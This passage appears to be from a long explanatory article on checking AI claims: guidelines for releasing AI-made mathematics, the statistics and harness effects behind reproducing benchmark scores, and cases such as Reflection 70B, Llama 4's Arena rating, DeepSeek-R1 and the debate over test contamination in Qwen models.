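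The group surveyed mathematicians, received more than 600 replies and published its guidelines on 29 September. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) begins by asking labs to stop testing advanced problems on private models altogether. The rest is for labs that carry on regardless. OpenAI drew on this advice for its October release and followed some of it:

| What AGMAI asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
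|---|---|
| No testing of advanced problems on private models | Defended the practice and continued it |
| The prompts for each result | Published them for ten |
| A chain of thought for each result, which may be a summary | Published ten summaries |
| Time taken and estimated cost | Gave an estimate in hours of ChatGPT Pro, averaging about three |
| The number of comparable problems the model failed to solve | Gave a total of about 4,000 attempted |
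| Formal proofs as far as possible | Had them for 42% of the results by 10 October |
| A repository that no AI lab controls | Used its own GitHub repository while looking for a community host |

The guidelines also call for a "challenge file", which contains only the statement to be proved. A program called comparator checks that the finished proof establishes exactly that statement, so a mathematician knows which few lines to read. The paper should make clear which results nobody has formalised.

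AGMAI objects to private testing mainly on grounds of fairness. In a statement that Constantin quotes, the group warns that if labs use models no one else has, mathematics may become a "two-tier system" in which the labs outpace everyone else. A mathematician could spend years on a problem and then lose it in an afternoon to a company's model that they never had the chance to use. Capucci (2026), a mathematician who welcomed the guidelines, highlighted their suggestion that labs would help more by giving all mathematicians equitable access to their best models. Access would also let outsiders try the prompts and measure a success rate themselves, which they can't do from published proofs alone.

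OpenAI replied that testing its internal models on mathematics helps it build better tools for scientists sooner, and that it was working to release the model responsibly. Open problems make a good test because no training data can contain a solution that nobody has found. But mathematicians with access to the model could pose the same problems, so this doesn't explain why only the company should run the test.

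On 26 October OpenAI announced three more discoveries, in mathematics, computer science and physics, but changed how it released them. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, the company described its manuscripts as "raw research data" and said it had asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organise groups to understand the results. Without being asked, other labs have disclosed some of the information AGMAI wants. When Anthropic reported weaknesses in cryptographic methods in July, it gave the cost, $100,000, and the wording of some of its prompts, according to Willison.

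### The dispute over Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes proof also led to an argument about credit. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician, had been working on a related proof with help from Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. *OpenAI solution for the Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* (Ferreira, 2026) reports his claim that this work influenced OpenAI's direction. The company denied any ties to other research, according to *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (Mills, 2026). Live Science reports that OpenAI also said Buckmaster's prompts from the previous two months could not have influenced its model.

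Both sides had formal proofs. Stan (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* that when OpenAI first announced its result, on a call with reporters, its opponents had already published Lean files. OpenAI released its own proof and Lean files the same day. That answered the doubt in Stan's headline but didn't settle whether one proof had influenced the other, since both could be correct either way. A shared unusual method may raise suspicion, but two groups working from the same published papers can arrive at the same idea.

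Settling the matter would require records of the model's training data, its agents' prompts, and which employees knew about Buckmaster's work and when. The weights would not be enough. Even if a tester could show that the model had never been trained on the Codex sessions, an employee might have heard about the approach and steered the agents towards it. In its guidelines, AGMAI asks labs to search the literature and cite the origin of every related idea, even one that the model found independently. This deals with part of the problem, but it doesn't help with unpublished work, the subject of Buckmaster's complaint.

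### Other results that are easy to check

Other results besides proofs can be hard to find and easy to check. If a model reports the factors of a huge number, anyone can check them by multiplying. If it finds a weakness in a cipher, a working attack demonstrates it. A counterexample can likewise refute a general claim, and 78 of the 372 October results are counterexamples. In advanced mathematics, however, showing that an example has the right properties may take a long proof.

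Programs are a less certain case. Suppose a model writes a program that sorts lists. Anyone can run it on a thousand lists, but it may fail on the next one. A formal proof can cover every possible list, but somebody must first state what "sorted" means. If the statement requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it. The statement must also require that the output contain the same items as the input. This omission is easy to notice for a sorting program, but a complete description of correct behaviour for a banking system or a web browser could be very long, and people may disagree about what it should include.

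For other results, no such description exists. Harvey reports that the AI critic Gary Marcus warns that success in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, does not carry over to most real-world decisions. A kernel can't check a business plan, and by the time the plan's results are known, nobody knows how the alternatives would have turned out. In physics, a proof can show that a theory is mathematically consistent, but measurements are needed to show whether it describes nature.

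This method also can't check claims about a model's own behaviour. If a lab reports that its model rarely gives dangerous advice, the claim covers answers to millions of questions, most of which no one has asked yet. The lab can publish a thousand safe answers, and a reader can confirm that each is safe, but the lab may have left out dangerous ones. An outsider has to question the model to find out how often it gives dangerous advice.

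## Re-running a benchmark score

An outsider who re-runs a benchmark may get a different score even with the right weights. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) re-tested four small open-weight models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from an American mathematics competition. All four scored lower than their developers had reported: 37.0% instead of 43.1%, 29.7% instead of 46.7%, 32.0% instead of 34.2%, and 36.3% instead of 43.1%.

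A re-run score can differ from the published one without cheating, because scores depend on the evaluation harness and on luck as well as on the weights. But luck alone should raise some scores and lower others. All four scores fell, which may mean that developers tend to publish their better runs.

### From a question to a score

The harness, the software that runs a benchmark, turns each multiple-choice question into a prompt by setting the order of the options, their labels and the wording of the instructions. In *There Is No Neutral Harness*, Parupudi (2026) gave the same 3,679 questions to 12 open-weight models in 26 formats, all of which testers use in practice. Google's Gemma 4 31B scored from 31% to 89% with the same weights. When the labels changed from letters to digits, the smaller Qwen3 14B replaced Gemma in first place, whatever the order of the options.

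The harness may also show the model some solved examples before the question. The usual number is five for MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and eight for GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, according to RLHF Book's *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*. Parupudi showed none, so his range does not include any effect of such examples.

Chat models are also built to receive messages in a particular layout, often with a system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the user's text. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that models tuned to follow instructions did worse on mathematics without their usual layout. A tester can choose the system prompt for an open-weight model. Most companies hide the system prompts of their chat products, and Michaelov and colleagues name Claude as one of the few whose company publishes any part of its prompt.

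Scores also depend on the sampling settings, which govern how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities. A higher temperature makes less probable tokens more likely to be picked, and a setting called top-p excludes the least probable ones. In tests by Hochlehnert and colleagues, changing the temperature moved scores by up to 15 points and changing top-p moved them by up to 8. The limit on answer length matters too, because a model that reaches the limit halfway through a calculation gets no marks. The developers the researchers surveyed had used limits from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens.

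Some of those developers ran the test once, and others averaged as many as 64 runs. Averaging makes a score steadier without systematically raising it, but counting a question as solved if any attempt succeeds does raise the score. A model that solves a problem 30% of the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. A score therefore means little unless the lab reports both the number of attempts and how it combined them.

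The harness then has to find the answer in the model's text. If the correct answer is 0.5 and the model writes "1/2", a program that compares the characters will mark it wrong. *dQwen3.5* (2026) re-scored other teams' models with its own harness, and the median difference from the published scores was about two points over 18 comparisons. But Dream-7B fell from 57.9% to 44.5% on a programming test. The paper attributes the drop to differences in how the two harnesses generated the code or cleaned it up afterwards.

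A tester can score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the four options, instead of searching its written answer. The choice between these methods had the largest effect in Parupudi's experiment. The models averaged 75% under his standard set-up, but 31% when a question counted as correct only if the model got it right by both methods. Requiring correct answers across different option orders instead gave an average of 60%. Parupudi did not separate wrong answers from answers that the program failed to read, so some of the lowest scores may reflect software failures. He also tested only multiple-choice questions, on models of up to 70 billion weights, and doesn't claim that the largest commercial models would vary as much.

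An agent, which works through a task in many steps, also needs a program that runs its commands, gives it tools such as a web browser, and decides when to stop. This program is called a scaffold or harness. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collects results from SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. On a smaller version of the test, the largest change for a single model was nearly 48 points.

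Those are extreme cases. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared eight models and four scaffolds across many benchmarks, and the gap between the best and worst models was about five times the gap between the best and worst scaffolds. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), which tests organising scattered information, seven of nine models varied by at most 2.3 points between scaffolds. So the scaffold seldom makes a weak model beat a strong one, but it can change the order of two models that are a few points apart, or prevent others from reproducing an honestly reported score.

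The last part of the harness is the grader. For open-ended tasks, it is often another language model, which adds its own variation. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of the same 95 LiveMCPBench tasks in the same configuration, with scores ranging from 57.9% to 76.8%. The agent worked differently each time, and the grader also wrote new marking criteria for every run. Once a company retires a closed grader model, nobody can re-run the benchmark exactly, even if the model under test is fully open.

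### Why temperature zero is not enough

The same prompt often gives different texts even at temperature zero, where the program always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by Horace He, reports 1,000 runs of a large Qwen3 model at temperature zero with the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman". The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

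As in training, the differences start with rounding. A computer that keeps only three significant digits would round 1,000 plus 4 to 1,000, and adding another 4 would give 1,000 again. But if it added the two 4s first, it would get 8, and 1,000 plus 8 rounds to 1,010. A model's calculations contain enormous numbers of such sums. The order of addition rarely changes which token scores highest, but it can when two tokens are almost tied, and everything after that token may then be different.

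The GPU's scheduling can change the order in which numbers are added during training, but He found that it doesn't explain the variation when a finished model runs. The usual operations then add in a fixed order, as long as the server is processing the same batch of requests. The order changes with the size of the batch. A server handles many users' prompts together, and when there are only a few, it splits each long sum among several processing units to keep them all busy. The answer a tester gets can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment.

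Thinking Machines Lab rewrote three operations so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 runs then gave the same text. In a separate speed test, the first version of this change slowed a job from 26 seconds to 55, and an improved version took 42.

Other engineers have since extended the method to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good answers, according to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026). The paper also describes an approach called LLM-42 that slows the server less. The server generates text in the ordinary fast way, checks it, and goes back if the check finds a mismatch. It runs the check only for requests that need repeatable output, so a server with few such requests loses little speed.

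These methods guarantee the same text only with the same type of hardware and the same software versions. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) points out that testers often can't choose their hardware. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and one model's AIME 2024 score varied by up to 8 points. Some of that variation is probably chance, since they sampled at a temperature of 0.8 on a test with only 30 questions.

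Repeatable output helps a tester trace a discrepancy, because any change in the text must come from a change in the set-up. But it doesn't make the score a better estimate of the model's ability, because a repeatable run that scored high by chance will get the same high score every time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to the statistics of testing, advises against changing the temperature just to reduce variation and recommends asking each question several times instead.

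### How large a gap counts as a failure

Suppose a lab reports 80% on 500 questions, and a tester with the same weights and harness gets 77%. To decide whether the re-run has failed to reproduce the result, the tester needs to know how much the score would vary by chance.

The 500 questions are a sample of all the similar questions that someone could have written. The standard error from sampling is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 500), which is about 0.018, or 1.8 points. Two standard errors either side of the score give a range of roughly 76.5% to 83.5% for the model's score on an unlimited supply of such questions. This range is useful for judging the model's ability, but it doesn't apply to a re-run, because the tester asked the same 500 questions as the lab.

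In a re-run, only the model's answers vary. If a model always solves 350 of 500 questions, never solves 50, and solves each of the other 100 half the time, it will average 400 correct answers, or 80%. Only the 100 uncertain questions contribute to the standard deviation between runs, which is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 questions, or 1 percentage point. The standard deviation would be zero for a model that always gives the same answers.

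Both the lab's run and the tester's run vary in this way, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of √2 × 1, or about 1.4 points. Researchers commonly treat a gap as real when it is more than about twice the standard deviation, here 2.8 points. The tester's gap of 3 points is just above that threshold and would arise by chance about one time in thirty. A tester who used the 1.8-point figure by mistake would accept gaps of up to 5 points and miss many real failures.

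More runs make the test stricter. If the lab and the tester each average ten runs, a gap of 0.9 points counts as a failure. If the lab publishes only one run, the tester can still average several runs to reduce the random variation in their own score, but they can't reduce it in the lab's.

| What the lab and the tester compare (80% on 500 questions) | Gap that counts as a failure |
|---|---|
| One run each | About 2.8 points |
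| The lab's single run with the average of ten re-runs | About 2.1 points |
| Averages of ten runs each | About 0.9 points |

These thresholds apply only to the example. The tester has to measure the actual variation by running the whole test several times. *InfoOrgBench* ran one model three times, and the model's average score changed by at most 0.4 points, although its score on a single task changed by 5.9 points on average between two runs. These changes mostly cancelled out in the average, but they cancel much less on a short test. On AIME 2024, one question is worth 3.3 points, and Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least 30 runs.

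The simple formula for the standard error also assumes that the questions are independent. If ten of them concern the same passage, a model that misunderstands the passage may get all ten wrong. Published error bars often ignore this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical testing pipelines are 40% to 60% too small. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing scores, warns that the correct standard error can be more than three times the usual one when a test samples the same question repeatedly. A similar problem can arise in a re-run if a model used as a grader is stricter on one day than on another, because the difference affects many questions at once.

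A gap above the threshold could come from a difference in the harness, the hardware or the weights, or from a mistake in the original report. Before accusing anyone, the tester should repeat the test with the lab's own software on the same type of GPU. If the lab has published its model's answer to every question, the tester can also see which questions the two runs answered differently. For example, if the tester's run missed fifteen questions that the lab's run got right, and all fifteen contain fractions, the problem is probably in how the software extracts answers.

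### Reflection 70B

On 5 September 2024 Matt Shumer, head of the start-up HyperWrite, announced Reflection 70B, a model he had made by further training Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. He called it the world's top open-source model. Davison, in *IBM experts break down LLM benchmarks and best practices*, quotes his claim that it beat GPT-4o on every benchmark tested.

People downloaded the weights and ran the tests. The Decoder (2024) reported that the testing company Artificial Analysis found the model did worse than the Llama model it came from. Shumer replied that a faulty upload had left the public files a mixture of several models, and that the copy on his own servers did better. He gave a few people private access to a model. By 9 September outsiders had still not reproduced the scores, and some were accusing him of fraud, according to VentureBeat's *Meet the new most powerful open source AI model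 in the world* (2024). He wrote "I got ahead of myself" in an apology the next day.

About a month after the launch Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive had supplied the training data, published an explanation together with weights, training data, training scripts and evaluation code. He said that a bug in the evaluation code, in the part that handled replies from an outside service, had raised some of the scores. VentureBeat's *Reflection 70B saga continues as training data provider releases post-mortem report* (2024) lists the old and new figures:

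| Test | Announced | Revised by Chaudhary |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 89.9% | 90.94% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 55.3% | 55.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 91% | 89.02% |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 79.7% | 70.8% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 99.2% | 95.22% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 90.13% | 87.63% |

The 8.9-point drop on MATH is far too large to be due to chance, even if the test had only 500 questions. HumanEval has 164 questions, so the 2-point drop there is a difference of about three questions and could easily be due to chance.

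The new release let outsiders check the revised scores but not the original ones. A Reddit user pointed out that Chaudhary could have trained a new model during the month. Some users had also suspected that the hosted version secretly passed their prompts to Anthropic's Claude, which Chaudhary denied. A hash of the weights would have helped with these doubts. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it changes if the file does. If, on launch day, Shumer had published the hash of the weights he tested, anyone could have checked whether the files that appeared later were the same.

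### Llama 4 and the Arena leaderboard

Meta's public weights worked, but the best-known score came from different weights. That score was from Arena, a website formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena. Visitors type a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and the site calculates ratings from the votes.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, it advertised an Arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" (announcement reproduced in Willison, *Llama 4*). Users soon asked why the downloadable model behaved differently. Arena replied that Meta should have made it clearer that the version on the leaderboard was a model customised to optimise for human preference (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena also published more than 2,000 of the comparisons. In these, the experimental model tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons,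 according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Arena then tested the released model, which ranked 32nd.

A careful reader of the announcement could have noticed that the rating belonged to another version, but could not have learned how that version differed. The problem also extended beyond one leaderboard. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results had been "fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Each of those scores could be correct even though no single model had produced them all.

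Soon after the Llama 4 release, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of Arena covering 243 models and two million votes. They found that Arena let companies test several unnamed variants of a model and publish only the best. Meta had tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. Several of the auditors disclosed that they worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

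Picking the best of many results inflates a rating even if the variants are equally good, because the winner is likely to have been lucky. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a Cohere model, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly answered that the margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise, but picking the highest rating turns that noise into an upward bias. With margins of about 20 points either way, the best of 27 identical copies would on average be rated about 20 points too high.

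The two sides also disagreed about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues had simulated gains of up to about 100 points, but Arena objected that this figure depended on how much the simulated variants differed, which the researchers had chosen. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking to nothing as new votes came in. New votes do remove the effect of luck, because they weren't used to choose the variant, but the company has still had 27 chances to find out what Arena's voters like. Arena regards that as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models, but a company can use it to find the most pleasing style instead.

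Companies also receive the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues trained a small model on varying amounts of Arena data. Its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% with no Arena data to 49.9% when Arena data made up 70% of the training mix. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has a fixed set of 500 prompts and uses a language model as its judge. So the experiment shows that training on Arena data helps on similar prompts, but it doesn't measure the gain on Arena itself.

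Arena has since changed some of its rules. Its policy of 30 April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, restricts the leaderboard to models the public can use. A company that wants a rating published at launch, before general release, must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the public version. Any model tested anonymously keeps a "preliminary" rating until enough people have voted on the released version.

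These rules directly address the Llama 4 case. But Singh and colleagues had also asked Arena to publish the score of every variant and to limit how many a company may test at a time, for example to three. Arena still allows several private variants and reports their results only to the company, so a reader can't tell whether a rating belongs to the only variant a company tested or to the best of thirty.

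### What a lab has to publish

For other people to re-run a score, a lab has to release:

- the exact weights it tested, with their hash
- the questions and the accepted answers, in the version it used
- the harness code with the full prompts, including the system prompt and any solved examples, and the rules for extracting and grading answers
- the sampling settings, the length limit, the number of attempts and how they became one score
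- the scaffold and tools, if the model worked as an agent
- the software versions, type of GPU and numerical precision
- the model's answer to every question and the score of each run.

Running the test already produces most of this. A lab can pack the software and settings into a container, a file that recreates the same software on another machine, as Hochlehnert and colleagues did. Ai2's *Reproducibility Resources* recommends making containers with Docker and running tests with a shared harness that supports hundreds of them. The saved answers are also useful to people who can't afford to run the model. Anyone can recalculate every number in Parupudi's paper from his records in about ten seconds on an ordinary processor.

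The serious objection is to publishing the questions, because they can then end up in training data, and developers can keep adjusting a method until it does well on them. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw signs of this. Several models trained by reinforcement learning had improved on AIME 2024, but the gains mostly didn't carry over to AIME 2025. The 2025 problems were harder, which may explain part of the difference, but probably not all of it, because models trained on worked solutions kept more of their gains.

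Secret questions avoid this problem, but outsiders can't re-run the score without them. They are also hard to keep secret from the developer of a closed model, because the tester has to send them to the company's servers. If the weights are released, the tester can run the model on their own machine without showing the questions to anyone.

A lab can keep a test's questions secret until a new version replaces it and then publish them, as happens every year with AIME. Until then, it can report two scores from the same harness, one on public questions that anyone can re-run and one on secret questions held by an outside tester. If others reproduce the public score, readers know that the harness works as described, but they still have to trust the tester for the secret score. If the two sets are equally hard, a much higher score on the public questions would suggest that the model had learned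 them.

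## Claims about training that weights alone cannot settle

Someone who downloads a model can run it as often as they like, but the files don't record what text the developers trained it on, how much they spent, or which versions they tried and dropped.

Outsiders cannot work out what a model cost to train from its weights alone. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of arithmetic operations in training by multiplying the number of weights the model uses for each token by the number of tokens in the training text, and then by six. The largest of the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a release from a university institute in Abu Dhabi, uses 23.6 billion weights per token, which anyone can work out from the files. Its pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict general text, covered 15.1 trillion tokens, which gives about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. But outsiders know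 the token count only because the developers published it, since a copy trained on half as much text would fill the same 758 gigabytes. To convert operations into dollars, they would also have to know how efficiently the hardware ran, what it cost per hour and how many failed runs to include.

### Changing one thing at a time

To test a claim that one ingredient improved a model, researchers need a second model that is identical except for lacking that ingredient, as with the invented lab's attention layer.

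Such pairs are rare even in very open releases. One *K2-Horizon* model has about 36 billion weights but uses fewer than 5 billion for each token. It nearly matches a 32-billion-weight model from the same family that uses all its weights for every token. The team trained both on the same data, so the data can't explain the result. But their designs differ in three ways at once. The 36-billion-weight model divides most of its layers into small "experts" and runs only a few of them per token, applies the same idea to part of its attention layers, and adds a new kind of gate there.

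The pair therefore doesn't show how much the new attention layer contributed. Finding out would take another training run with ordinary attention, which an outsider could do with a small model because the team released its data, settings and training code.

### DeepSeek-R1: a method without its data

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. DeepSeek claimed in the accompanying paper that rewarding a model for correct final answers is enough to teach it to reason, without worked examples from people.

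This training is a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, and a program scores each attempt 1 if the final answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. DeepSeek's algorithm, GRPO, then subtracts the group's average from each score. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. GRPO also divides these values by their standard deviation. It then makes the tokens in attempts with positive values more likely and the tokens in attempts with negative values less likely.

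*DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, *Nature* version, September 2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised the model's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek released the weights of the resulting model, R1-Zero, as well as R1, some smaller models and samples of the data, but kept the full training data and much of the training code private.

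Within days of R1's release, Hugging Face, a company that hosts downloadable models, started a public project, Open-R1, to recreate the missing data and code. By May 2025 it had finished the first of three planned steps. It had collected 350,000 checked solutions written by R1 and used them to train a 7-billion-weight model that roughly matched one of DeepSeek's own small models. This replicated DeepSeek's finding that a small model can learn from R1's answers. It didn't test whether rewards alone produce reasoning, because the solutions came from a model that could already reason. Other groups tested that by applying reinforcement learning directly to base models, which have had only general training on text.

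The *Nature* version and the expanded preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), added many details that someone rebuilding the model would need. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training because their correctness is hard to judge automatically. It had a model write test cases for 7,655 competition programming problems because the contest websites don't publish theirs. The preprint also lists 26,000 mathematics questions, 22,000 science questions and 15,000 logic questions. The number of programming questions is unclear, though anyone with the data could count them. A table gives 17,000 for competition problems and bug fixes together, but the text gives 17,000 competition problems plus 8,000 bug fixes.

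The new version also reports scores for three intermediate models. One of them, which was trained on a few thousand conversational examples meant to make its answers readable, scored only 59.0% on AIME. Guo and colleagues attribute the low score to the small size of that set. They may be right, but testing this would require training the model again on a larger set of the same kind.

The cost figure drew the most attention. DeepSeek put the training of R1 at $294,000, or 147,000 GPU-hours at $2 each, the rate Ettinger and colleagues used for Olmo 3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says under its headline that the company made the model for $300,000, but the article explains that this came on top of about $6 million for the base model. Reinforcement learning and related steps therefore made up less than 5% of the total, and readers cannot check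 either cost against the weights.

The referees also asked whether R1 had been trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models, as researchers at OpenAI reportedly suspected. DeepSeek replied that it had not copied reasoning examples from OpenAI to train R1, although the base model's training data included web pages that probably contained AI-written text. Lewis Tunstall, a referee who works at Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he couldn't be completely sure, but that replications by other labs suggested the training method works well enough without such copying. The replications make DeepSeek's answer plausible but don't establish what it did, because a company could copy outputs even if it didn't need to.

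Another referee, Subbarao Kambhampati, said in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models doesn’t provide all the answers* that DeepSeek had "basically showed its hand", so that others could verify and improve the algorithms. That is fair for the algorithm, but testing it also depends on the base model, and many groups used one whose training data they had never seen.

### The dispute over Qwen

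That base model was usually one of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, which are small, free to download and good at mathematics. Researchers announced one method after another for improving them with reinforcement learning, some with hardly any correct answers to learn from. In June 2025 Shao, Li and colleagues, in *Spurious Rewards* (2025), ran a comparison in which only the reward changed. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B in several versions, including one that assigned rewards at random, and measured the gains on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems:

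| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 points |
| The answer that most of the model's own attempts gave | 27.1 points |
| An incorrect answer | 24.1 points |
| Nothing in particular (random) | 21.4 points |
| The right format, whatever the answer | 13.8 points |

Random rewards carry no information about mathematics, yet they produced a gain almost three-quarters as large as correct rewards did. A paper that reported only a 20-point gain on this model would therefore offer little evidence that its method works. Random rewards often produced no gain in Meta's Llama 3 or in OLMo 2, a fully open model.

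Shao and colleagues traced the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that limits how far one round of training can move a token's probability, typically to 20% either way. Random rewards push the probability up as often as down. Once it has risen by more than 20%, the algorithm ignores further pushes up but still applies pushes down, and after a fall of more than 20% it does the reverse. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the limits are 0.6 and 0.4, and their effects roughly cancel. For a token at 0.85, the upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach. Only the lower limit can apply, and its net effect is to raise the probability, so random rewards strengthen whatever the model already tends to do.

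Qwen2.5-Math tends to write its solutions as computer code, without running it, and these solutions are more often correct than its others. During training with uninformative rewards, the share of such solutions rose from 65% to over 90%. On this account, the model already used a helpful method, and the training made it use that method more often.

A month later, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) offered another explanation in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, that Qwen had seen the test problems during training. They gave the model the first part of each problem and let it continue. Given "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B completed the question word for word, including the condition that 2²⁴ be a perfect *n*th power, and correctly answered 7. The model could not have worked out the missing words through mathematical skill.

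| Given the first 60% of each problem | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500: rest of the problem reproduced exactly | 54.6% | 3.8% |
| MATH-500: correct answer given | 53.6% | 2.4% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025): rest reproduced exactly | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025): correct answer given | 2.0% | 1.0% |

The dates fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-Math came out in September 2024, after AIME 2024 but before AIME 2025. It could complete 6 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems in this way, but none from AIME 2025.

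Wu and colleagues then generated long arithmetic problems that no model could have seen and repeated the training on them. Correct rewards produced steady improvement, while random ones gave no reliable gain. They concluded that the earlier gains came mainly from the model recalling answers. However, the new problems were also pure calculation, whereas MATH-500 consists of competition mathematics, and because the answers had many decimal places, the researchers gave partial credit for being close. The gain from random rewards may have vanished because the model's coding habit is less useful for such problems.

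Alibaba had said that it removed test problems from the training data. According to the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), the developers filtered the pre-training text against MATH, the collection from which MATH-500 comes, by looking for matching runs of 13 words or symbols. Such a filter can miss a copy whose formulas are typeset differently. If Alibaba released the data, anyone could search it for any of the 500 problems that the filter missed. *DeepMath-103K* (2025) compared several smaller public datasets for reinforcement learning with MATH-500 and found near-copies of some problems in most of them.

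Without the data, both sides had to argue from the model's behaviour. In December 2025, Chen, Li and colleagues reported in *Exploration vs Exploitation* that random rewards also improved Llama models and QwQ, another Alibaba model, and argued that contamination couldn't fully explain the gains. They also rejected clipping as the cause. In their account, a model that is usually right produces few wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce, so the training harms it less.

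In *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (January 2026), Yan, Li and colleagues favored contamination as the explanation after examining the weights. They copied the internal signals of the trained Qwen model into the original, one layer at a time, to find which layers brought back the correct answers. Layers 18 to 20 seemed to trigger recall of a stored answer, and Llama had no such pattern. They could strengthen or weaken the effect by turning certain units in these layers up or down.

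This is the most detailed evidence for memorisation, and nobody could have gathered it from a closed model. But Yan and colleagues had no list of leaked problems, so they treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before the training and right afterwards. Problems the model had newly learned to solve would also fit that definition. They also counted the MinervaMath test as contaminated because scores on it rose sharply. Yet when Wu and colleagues gave the model 60% of each MinervaMath problem, it completed only one of the 272. The model might still have seen the problems, since *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) notes that this completion test misses some overlap.

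Part of the gain may also come from the test set-up. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on such training, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most had understated the models' starting scores. Alibaba employs one of the researchers who doubt that contamination is enough to explain the gain and two of those who defend that explanation, so the dispute isn't simply between the company and its critics.

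The evidence that Qwen2.5-Math had memorised much of MATH-500 is very strong, but how much of the 21.4 points this accounts for is still unknown. Searching the data would not be enough to find out. Someone would have to retrain the model without the leaked problems and then repeat the training with random rewards, which requires the data and the training code. The version of *Spurious Rewards* at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning recommends the easier precaution of testing new methods on several model families and always including a run with random rewards.

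### What fully open projects add

A few projects release enough for experiments of this kind. In 2023 the non-profit EleutherAI released Pythia, a set of models of several sizes, all trained on the same public data in the same order. The Olmo and Apertus releases include data, code and checkpoints. Hugging Face's SmolLM, a family of small models, is another example. Marin, which began at Stanford, publishes its experiments while they are running, including the ones that fail.

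*K2-Horizon*, from November 2026, is among the largest releases, with 380 checkpoints, 21.6 terabytes of training data, and logs from 58 training runs. The downloadable data is from pre-training. For later stages, the team points to the programs that generated the data. Rerunning them would produce only similar text, so this can't show whether a particular test question was in the original. About 10 trillion tokens of the pre-training text are also synthetic and may include test questions memorised by the models that wrote them, but anyone can search for these because the text is public.

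The saved checkpoints have already changed the Qwen debate. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took two checkpoints of OLMo 2, one from the end of pre-training and one from after training on another 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, about 0.1% of the amount used before. They trained both checkpoints 16 times each on the same stored set of answers with random rewards attached.

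When the answers came from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When they came from the later checkpoint, the earlier one gained 2.9 points and the later one 13.7. In each case both checkpoints had the same answers and rewards, so the difference must lie in the weights. This is a problem for Chen and colleagues' explanation, which depends on how many wrong answers get rewarded, and for contamination as a complete explanation, because the test problems were newly generated.

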